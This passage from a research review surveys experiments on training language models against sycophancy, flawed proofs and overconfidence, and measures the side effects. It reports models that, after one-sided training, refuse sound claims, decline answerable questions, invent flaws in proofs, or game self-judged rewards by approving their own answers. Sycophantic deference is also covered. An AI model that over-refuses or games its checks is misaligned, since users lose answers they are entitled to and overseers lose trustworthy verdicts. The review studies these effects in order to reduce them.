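| Arm | Flawed claims correctly refused | Sound claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning | 10% | 28.5% |
| Matched training | 100% | 1.1% |
| Scrambled training | 5% | 91.1% |

Matched training improved both kinds of judgment. Scrambled training taught the model to refuse but not when to refuse, because the fine-tuning data contained no information about which claims were flawed. The model could do no better than produce the kind of response it saw most often, which was apparently refusal. The reinforcement stage still used the correct rewards, but 60 steps did not correct the problem. A plausible reason is that when every sampled response to a prompt is a refusal, there is nothing better to reinforce.

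The scrambled model refuses nearly everything but scored only 5% on flawed claims, probably because a refusal didn't count if it described some other claim's flaw. The two columns also had different graders. Two AI rating sessions examined 40 responses per arm for flawed claims, while an automatic judge graded the responses to sound claims. That judge gave the scrambled model 56.2% on flawed claims, where the raters gave it 5%, and Yin calls automatic judges untrustworthy on this material, so the 91.1% for sound claims is uncertain. Still, a large gap between the arms probably remains, because a response that complains about another claim's flaw would be a wrongful refusal if the claim at hand were sound.

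The 1.1% figure needs similar caution because the automatic judge also supplied the reward during matched training, so the model may have learned what that judge accepts. A recheck of 18 of the model's responses to sound claims found no wrongful refusals in one rating session and one wrongful refusal in the other. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The study also has only one author and one model family, and its raters were AI models whose identities weren't recorded. The 40 responses per arm came from only eight task templates. Of the 281 sound claims, 276 were of the same kind as the training material, and Yin doesn't rule out overlap between the two sets. Only five were explicitly held out. Fine-tuning alone brought correct refusal of flawed claims to 100%, so it's unknown how much the penalty for false rejection contributed. The prompts resemble ordinary requests, but the training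 used the same kinds of prompt, so the results belong to the first distance. They show that badly matched training data can produce blanket refusal on the trained task, but not that this refusal spreads to other conversations.

### Right verdicts with invented flaws

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a made-up reason. The verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fatally flawed. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, a response in the required format originally earned

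1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on which problems the verifier lists. Suppose a proof fails because step 4 divides by zero. A verifier that misses this error, wrongly flags step 2, and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward.

A verifier that invents a flaw in a correct proof gives the proof a lower score and earns less reward, so the rule doesn't directly encourage false rejection. But the rule doesn't penalize invented objections to flawed proofs, and a model that learns to make them there might also make them about correct proofs.

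To prevent this, Shao and colleagues introduced *meta-verification*, which means checking the verifier's criticism. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The researchers trained another model to predict those grades, then multiplied its grade m into the reward:

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

An analysis that invents a flaw and gets m = 0 now earns no reward, even if its score for the proof is right. The average quality grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning them, so the true gain may be smaller.

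Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new training proofs automatically. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received full marks. This makes it less likely that a single false alarm will train the next verifier to reject good proofs.

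Some indirect evidence suggests that the final verifier accepts correct proofs. The proofs of fully solved competition problems passed all 64 checks. If each check had independently rejected 5% of correct proofs, only about 4% of them would have passed all 64. But the system kept rewriting proofs until one passed, which favors proofs the verifier readily accepts, and repeated checks by one model are not independent.

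Results from *AdvancedMathBench* suggest that models commonly reject flawed proofs without adequately explaining the flaw. Across 11 models, the share of flawed proofs caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its explanation agreed with the experts'. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Some of the explanations that didn't match the experts' were probably incomplete rather than invented.

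When the same researchers trained their own verifier, they tried to keep it from rejecting correct proofs. Experts had labeled about 2,000 difficult proofs, many of them flawed, and the researchers warned that training on these alone could bias the verifier toward rejection. They had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed further checks. Unlike meta-verification, which makes the reasons for a rejection more accurate, the added correct proofs give the verifier practice at accepting.

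### Collapse into approval

*Soft-SVeRL* describes an always-yes collapse, in which a model becomes too lenient toward its own answers. It occurred in a system that turns each instruction into a checklist, with items such as "exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris". The same model writes the response and judges each item, and its "yes" verdicts determine the reward. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following with fixed grading rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

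The researchers added labeled examples to keep the judge accurate and a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one item. A strong penalty could also suppress deserved approvals, so a developer who overcorrects for leniency could make the judge too strict. In runs of 100 steps, reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the IFEval score from 74.8% to 75.6%. The best version, which added recent responses to the judge's training data and used eight votes per item, reached 77.0%.

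In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a milder leniency that faded as training continued. Their models wrote a solution and a verdict on it in one response. A right solution with a right verdict earned 1, a right solution with a wrong verdict earned 0.5, and a wrong solution correctly marked as wrong earned 0.25. Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct, which earned more as their answers improved. Once that improvement slowed, they began to identify their mistakes. The final 7B model solved 44.1% of problems on average, compared with 41.7% for a model trained on answers alone, so learning to mark its own solutions wrong did not lower its accuracy.

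Their verdict scores also show that a model could judge answers with high accuracy by rejecting all of them. On one hard competition, the 1.5B model solved 4.6% of the problems and judged its own answers correctly 91.7% of the time, but calling every answer wrong would have been right 95.4% of the time. On the easier 500-problem set, it solved 56.8% and judged 81.0% of its answers correctly, while giving every answer the same verdict would have been right at most 56.8% of the time. Of these two scores, only the second is evidence that the model had learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

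### Keeping the critic in separate weights

Developers can rule out direct spillover by storing the critic's training separately from the weights that answer users. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts a reviewing persona into an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be switched on and off. The main model writes its reply with the adapter off. The system then turns the adapter on to review the reply, and deletes the review from the conversation before the next turn. Even a very suspicious reviewer therefore cannot change how the main model talks.

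The guarantee doesn't cover the review, which may still reject correct work. It also no longer holds if developers later use the reviews to train the main model, because the rewards could then pass the reviewer's habits to the main model. Keeping the two models separate also means the main model gains nothing from the reviewer's training, including any improvement in recognizing when its own reasoning is already correct.

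## Experiments that train models to resist users' claims

Developers also train models not to give in to users. Researchers have measured how this training affects models' acceptance of correct claims much more thoroughly than they have for verifier training.

These experiments train models to avoid *sycophancy*, which is deferring to a user's mistaken view. For example, a model that has correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital may switch to Sydney because the user says it is Sydney. Preference training probably contributes to sycophancy, since people tend to favor responses that agree with them.

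Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed an early remedy in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on true and false claims, each paired with a user who agreed or disagreed with it regardless of whether it was true. Before this training, the models agreed with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time.

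The test contained only incorrect sums, so a model that rejected every sum would also have passed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried correct sums too, but the models couldn't reliably recognize them as correct even when no user gave an opinion.

The researchers kept only claims that the model already judged correctly, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn that the user's opinion has no bearing on its truth. This left a less obvious gap in the training data. In the remaining examples, the user never knows anything the model doesn't, so training penalizes a model that contradicts everything users say but not one that ignores them completely.

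### Persuasion in both directions

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained one version of each model only to resist wrong arguments, and another equally on examples of resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones. To create the training data, they had two small models discuss trivia questions, with several alternative responses at each turn, and scored each response by how many right answers it contained or led to. They then used pairs of better and worse responses for preference training.

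In half of the test cases, the model had given a right answer and then received an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it had given a wrong answer and then received an argument for the right one.

| Model | Training | Right answers kept | Right corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
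| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training made the two smaller models more likely to reject any argument, but no better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. Their combined accuracy on the two halves of the test fell slightly. The largest model lost most of its willingness to accept corrections without getting better at keeping right answers. Balanced training raised combined accuracy for all three models, so it improved their sensitivity to whether an argument was right as well as shifting their criterion for accepting one.

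The balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B seems to have learned to compare the plausibility of its current answer with that of the proposed alternative. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers were enough to predict, in 96% of cases, whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

Resist-only training also lowered accuracy on questions that nobody had disputed. On 1,000 trivia questions, the 70B model's accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1% to 43.9%, averaged over three training runs that differed widely. The 8B model's fell from 61.6% to 32.0%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that in some runs the model had come to refuse to answer, but the study doesn't report how many of the lost answers were refusals and how many were mistakes. The effects of training spilled over into the model's own answers, although the questions came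 from the same trivia collection as the training dialogues. Balanced training kept the 70B model at 73.2%, but the 8B model still dropped to 54.7%.

How the researchers produced the dialogues may have made the damage worse. They told some speakers "You must ALWAYS disagree with the other agent" and never to change their answer. Resist-only training probably drew many of its preferred responses from these speakers, so the models may have learned to imitate their stubbornness as well as to hold on to right answers. The speakers were themselves models, so their arguments may differ from those of human users.

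### Accepting a hesitant user's correction

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained against sycophancy overcorrect. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, then asked again with the user suggesting the right answer but adding "I am not sure".

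The comparison included four methods. The first asked the model to reason step by step, without further training. The second fine-tuned the model on synthetic data of the kind Wei and colleagues had introduced. The third used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and rewarded only final answers. The fourth was the researchers' own method, SMART, which searches through many possible lines of reasoning. It rewards the final answer and also rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

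| Method | Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The other two models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed a similar pattern. Across all three, the fine-tuned versions accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of right suggestions, and the SMART versions accepted between 64.8% and 79.6%. The fine-tuned versions accepted 27 to 40 percentage points fewer right suggestions than untrained models given the step-by-step prompt. The study gives no acceptance rate for an untrained model without that prompt, so the exact loss from fine-tuning is unknown.

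SMART's result is surprising because the user appears to have been wrong throughout its training data. Beigi and colleagues define two training situations. In one, the user challenges a right answer, and in the other, the user's question contains an error. Training only on cases where the user is wrong therefore need not make a model reject most correct claims. A likely reason is that rewarding useful reasoning steps taught the models to work out the answer, which helps whether the user is right or wrong.

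Rejecting a suggestion in this test is sometimes reasonable. A user who offers no reason and admits to being unsure gives very little evidence, so the model has little basis for accepting a correct suggestion unless it can identify the answer as right on seeing it. The acceptance rates therefore reflect both openness to users and the model's own knowledge.

In the same study, fine-tuning on one form of disagreement did not make a model more resistant to a related form. When users challenged its right answers, LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on synthetic data in which users state opinions about claims ended up with the right answer 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% without that fine-tuning. SMART training on users' errors did carry over to these challenges, raising the figure to 31.6%.

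### Pressure without evidence, and evidence

A fairer test of stubbornness gives the model a good reason to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-turn test of this kind. The model first answers a question by itself. If the answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" without giving new information. If the answer is wrong, the next message includes a reference note that supports the right one.

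Abandoning a right answer in the first case is *unsupported yielding*. Ma and colleagues call correcting a wrong answer in the second case "rational updating". It is a form of *warranted updating*, which means changing a wrong answer when given good evidence. The researchers also presented each note as the user's own claim, beginning "I think", to test whether the speaker mattered.

The experiments tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA asks about obscure people and things, EX-FEVER asks whether claims are true or false, and AQuA contains algebra word problems. Before training, Qwen3-8B yielded to users' claims in 17% of cases on average, and the other three models in 50% to 74%. When given a note, all four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's own claim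 lowered that rate by 7 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training. Anti-pressure training taught a model to keep its right answers when a user objected. This training is one-sided because the user is always wrong in its examples. Updating training taught the model to correct wrong answers when it received evidence. Joint training combined both sets of examples. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama-3.1-8B after two of these kinds of training. The first updating figure is for a plain reference note, and the second is for the same note presented as the user's claim.

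| Questions | Yielding after anti-pressure training | Updating after anti-pressure training | Yielding after joint training | Updating after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

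On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced warranted updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Before training, the model had corrected about 80% of its wrong answers when shown a note, so it lost most of its ability to respond to evidence. The same kind of training improved both behaviors on PopQA. It also improved both for Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, where yielding fell by 21.3 points and warranted updating rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points.

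Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse, though some of the losses were very small. The TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions, so the three-point loss in the table amounts to about two questions. In five of the 12, at least one measure of updating fell by more than ten points. In the other four combinations, all involving Qwen3, the model yielded more often after training than before it.

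Training a model only to update its answers can cause the opposite problem. On AQuA, this training made Llama-3.1-8B 15.0 points more likely to correct a wrong answer when given a note, but also 11.7 points more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure.

Joint training reduced yielding and improved both measures of updating in nine of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, it kept four fifths of the reduction in yielding and eliminated the loss of updating. This is good evidence that the one-sided examples caused the loss, though the joint version also had more training data. In the other seven combinations, including Llama-3.1-8B on AQuA, at least one measure got worse. This tradeoff doesn't seem to depend on the preference method, since joint training still produced one in six of the 16 combinations when the researchers trained the models to imitate only the preferred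 responses.

Every note in the updating test supports the right answer, so a model that believed any note would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues did not test false or conflicting evidence, so some of the gains from joint training could reflect greater trust in notes rather than better judgment.

### Shared internal components

Learning to resist pressure may make a model worse at using evidence because yielding to pressure and updating on evidence involve some of the same neurons. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior in each model. Between 38% and 90% of these were the same for both behaviors, depending on the model and question set, while chance would produce an overlap of less than 0.03%. Messages that applied pressure and messages that gave evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions.

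Some of that similarity may come from the choice of control. The researchers compared each kind of message with a conversation that had no second message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up could appear in both groups. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have been a better control.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a broader explanation. A model constantly revises its answers in response to new information in a conversation, which they call *in-context updating*. They describe sycophancy as a failure of this useful process, in which the model gives too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

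In one experiment, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given the same wrong claims attributed to different sources. The models adopted the claims more often when they came from an expert or a textbook than when they came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is simply trying to please the user.

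Their evidence for a tradeoff is of three kinds, none of which involves training. The first is a comparison between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's claim in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the claims were right and half were wrong, so neither model's rates are clearly better. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two kinds of speaker, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5. But the models also differ in many other ways. For example, if Opus 5 is more confident in its initial answers, it would resist every source more, whether or not Anthropic had trained it to resist users.

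The second kind of evidence avoids this problem by changing one model at a time. The researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back. In two smaller open models they also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Both methods could make models accept fewer of users' claims, but the models then also accepted fewer claims from trustworthy sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. The instructions mentioned only the user, so the drop for other sources was a side effect. But an instruction lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt, and training may work differently.

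Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy in two open models to find 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported it, and set them to zero. After this change, Llama-3.1-8B gave way in 48.6% of cases, down from 84.7%, when users challenged an answer it had already given. Most other abilities barely changed, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The deletion also weakened useful updating. The researchers measured how far a trustworthy source's claim moved a model toward the answer it named, using log-odds, which register shifts in probability even when the final answer stays the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, movement toward right answers shrank by 53% and toward wrong answers by 40%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 25% and 36%. Neither model consistently kept the useful updating while losing the harmful kind.

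When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from trustworthy sources, 30% to 39% matched the weights they had found using sycophancy. Only about 1% matched when they selected weights based on recalling facts. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave matches of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and responding to trustworthy sources rely on only some of the same weights.

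### Why the tradeoff is common but not fixed

If training reduces yielding by weakening shared components, it will tend to reduce warranted updating too. That would explain why the tradeoff is so common, but the amount of sharing doesn't determine how bad it is. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B had the most overlap among its top neurons on all four question sets, yet joint training produced a tradeoff on only one. Qwen3-8B had the least overlap on three of the four, and joint training produced a tradeoff on three.

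Shared components also don't prevent a model from treating good and bad claims differently. The same neurons could help it consider any new claim, while other parts determine how much weight the claim deserves. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviors by removing from each steering pattern the part it shared with the other. On TruthfulQA, the number of steering setups that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. Many of the gains were only one or two questions, so this is weak evidence. The nine successes of joint training and the balanced persuasion results are better evidence that a model can improve at both accepting good claims and resisting bad ones.

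### From users' claims to proofs

For a verifier trained on proofs, disputing users' claims would be spillover at the second distance. In these experiments, it is much closer to the trained task, since most of the training examples already involved disagreement. The studies therefore show that one-sided training can make models reject correct claims, but most of their results don't show that such rejection spreads. The main exception is the refusals after resist-only persuasion training. Nearly all the tests also start with a dispute or a correction, so they can't detect whether a model denies true facts that a user mentions in passing or words its undisputed answers more cautiously.

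Resisting a user also takes a different skill from checking a proof. A model under pressure has already given an answer, and if that answer is right, it can succeed by repeating it without examining anything. A verifier usually has no earlier answer and has to check whether each step of an argument follows. If nearly all the training proofs are flawed, the two tasks become much more alike, because a verifier can then succeed by rejecting every proof without reading it.

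Shapira and colleagues' deletion experiment included one test that resembles checking work, which measured how often the models gave positive feedback on mathematical solutions. After the deletion, positive feedback rose from 47.3% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33.8% to 43.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting random weights also raised it somewhat, and feedback on arguments and poems showed no consistent pattern, so the increase may be noise. But these results give no sign that weakening a model's deference to users' claims makes it a harsher critic of mathematical work.

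## Experiments that train models to state uncertainty or decline to answer

Developers also train models to doubt their own answers. One method trains the model to give a confidence score with each answer. The other rewards it for saying "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong or when the question has no answer. Neither method teaches the model to check work, so these experiments don't test whether verifier training makes models hedge. They do show how many right answers a model loses when developers directly train it to doubt itself.

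### Confidence as a number

Damani and colleagues tested the calibration reward described earlier, which is higher for correct answers and for accurate confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they deleted one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with a reward for correctness alone.

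The table reports *calibration error*. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to bands with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
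|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one point on the trained subject and changed it little elsewhere. Two other starting models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also scored within 1.5 points of their ordinarily trained versions.

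The researchers trained one variant to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics run, and its accuracy on other subjects did fall, to 43.8%. The drop came from errors in reporting answers rather than from doubt. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

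A large calibration error on easy questions doesn't show up in the averages. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the HotpotQA-trained model got 91.3% right with a calibration error of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of that error, because only 8.7% of the answers were wrong and confidence can't exceed 100%. The rest, at least 0.21, must be underconfidence. The model therefore hedged too much on these questions, with an average stated confidence between 61% and 79%.

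The same model was overconfident on hard questions. It got 12.1% right on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, and by the same reasoning its average confidence was between 22% and 46%. On TriviaQA, where it got 60.8% right, the calibration error was only 0.06. Its confidence was lower on tests where it got fewer questions right, but it varied less than its accuracy did.

A plausible cause is the base-rate effect described earlier. The model correctly answered only about 44% of held-out questions similar to those it was trained on, so training may have made its confidence too low on easy questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics-trained model correctly answered 69% of questions similar to its own training questions and was at least as underconfident on CommonsenseQA.

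Calibration training still helped the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on those easy questions. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 73% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored 50%, which is chance, because it was nearly certain of everything. In signal detection terms, calibration training improved sensitivity but left overall confidence too low for this subject.

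### Why stated confidence bunches on a few values

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B mostly reported confidence values of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 before any special training. As noted earlier, reinforcement learning is slow to teach a model values that it rarely states.

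The reward for varying confidence is also small. A model that is right on 44.4% of questions and always reports 44.4% confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, and its average squared penalty is 0.444 × 0.556, or about 0.25. The model that Damani and colleagues trained reached 0.19 on such questions, so separating likely from unlikely answers gained it only about 0.06 per question, while turning a wrong answer into a right one gains a full point. Their model did use the whole range, with many confidence scores between 0.4 and 0.8, but a model could use only a few safe values and lose little reward.

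Fine-tuning on example confidence values avoids part of this problem because the developer chooses the values. Steyvers and colleagues asked each model the same question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They converted this into the accuracy that usually accompanied that level of agreement, and added a little random noise so the model wouldn't memorize a few round numbers. They then trained the model to give its most common answer with this confidence value. Calibration error on the three training subjects fell by an average of 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy barely changed, as we'd expect when a model is trained on its own answers.

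### How far trained confidence transfers

The same study tested two kinds of transfer. The first was to new subjects: medicine, law and common misconceptions. The models' confidence improved on these subjects too, though less than on the trained ones.

The second kind of transfer was to a new way of expressing confidence, in which a model chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on numerical confidence didn't reliably improve these choices, or vice versa. Models trained on both tasks improved more broadly. If training on one task had given the models a general sense of their own reliability, we would expect them to improve on both, so much of what they learned was probably specific to how they had to report their confidence. That makes it less likely that training on confidence scores alone would change how a model words an ordinary reply.

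Training can also target how a model words its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, which samples several answers to each question, adds words such as "possibly" or "likely" according to how well the samples agree, and fine-tunes the model on the result. After tuning, the model's hedges matched its consistency better, while its accuracy held up and its underlying answers changed little. Training a model to hedge need not make it hedge everything, since a model that always gives the same date would learn to state it firmly. It would do so even if the date were wrong, because the hedges are based on consistency rather than correctness.

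### Abstention at different penalties

*Reinforced Hesitation*, the method that Mohamadi and colleagues propose, uses the abstention reward described earlier, in which a wrong answer costs λ points. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems at several values of λ. These are the results on 2,538 held-out problems:

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
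| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each wrong one removed. The second increase is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not for homework help. The λ = 10 model is behaving as trained, but on ordinary questions it would withhold about a quarter of the answers that the λ = 1 model gets right.

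Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt had little effect on how often the model abstained. When the researchers trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, its abstention rate differed by 8 percentage points between λ = 0 and λ = 10, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

Models trained on logic puzzles showed a sharper difference between how often they declined easy and hard problems. In these puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which. Qwen3-1.7B models trained with moderate penalties declined roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300.

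Many of the declined puzzles were within the models' reach. The λ = 1 model solved 77.5% of puzzles on the first attempt and declined 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and declined 0.5%. About four fifths of the additional answers were right, well above the 50% threshold that λ = 1 implies. However, the model reasons afresh on each attempt, so it may have declined only when it hadn't found a solution, rather than withholding answers it had found.

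### Abstention on questions with no answer

Some questions have no answer because they leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline such questions and say what was missing. About 30% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" scored 0.3, and correctly identifying the missing information added 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

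Under this rule, a model should decline a question only if it estimates that the question probably has no answer, because it gains nothing by declining one that is merely hard. The researchers also trained versions with a weaker penalty for needless abstention, with no such penalty, and without unanswerable questions.

| Version | Right on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
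|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Compared with the original model, Abstain-R1 looks like an improvement with almost no downside. It declined seven times as many unanswerable questions and answered more of the answerable ones correctly, while needless abstention rose by only 1.6 points. On a second benchmark that wasn't used in training, needless abstention rose by 1.5 points and accuracy by 0.4.

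The version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1, and hardly ever said "I don't know". So the abstention training did lead to fewer right answers. Comparing Abstain-R1 with the original model obscures this loss because the original model was already declining nearly a fifth of the answerable questions.

Removing the penalty made Abstain-R1 decline more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable, without making it better at telling them apart. If we count "I don't know" as flagging a question as unanswerable, the model has a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of +0.2 with the penalty. Without it, sensitivity is still about 1.3, but the criterion falls to −0.3. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell by 11 points.

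### The DeclineCraft comparison

The clearest evidence of lost answers comes from a test by researchers who didn't develop the abstention-trained models. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Before a model answered, a search tool gave it five passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. That copy contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides, were about later additions to the game, so a model should admit that it doesn't know.

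The benchmark counts false rejections, such as insisting that copper horse armor doesn't exist, as a third kind of response, separate from abstentions. Letting models reason at length made false rejections more common when they had no passages to read. Across 13 models, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into false rejections and only 51 false rejections into abstentions. Models can therefore come to doubt the user's premise more while doubting their own knowledge less.

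Thakur and colleagues compared Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models, all trained to abstain, with the models they came from. The Trust-Align developers had used preference training to make their models answer only from supplied documents and decline otherwise. The attempt rates for the two original models under the standard prompt can be derived from their reported accuracies.

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
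|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | not reported |
| Abstain-R1 | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align 3B became very good at declining questions it couldn't answer, but it also declined 395 of the 700 that it could have looked up in the wiki. Its original model scored 43.2% on those 395, or about 171 right answers. Losing those answers accounts for about nine tenths of the fall in accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7%. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the questions it attempted, so it had not become much worse at answering. The 7B version declined 401 answerable questions, and its original model scored 52.4% on them.

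Whether the models declined too often depends on how much harm wrong answers do. At λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, declining the whole group of 395 was slightly better than answering it, and for the 7B model the choice was close to even. If wrong answers do little harm, both models lost a great deal by declining.

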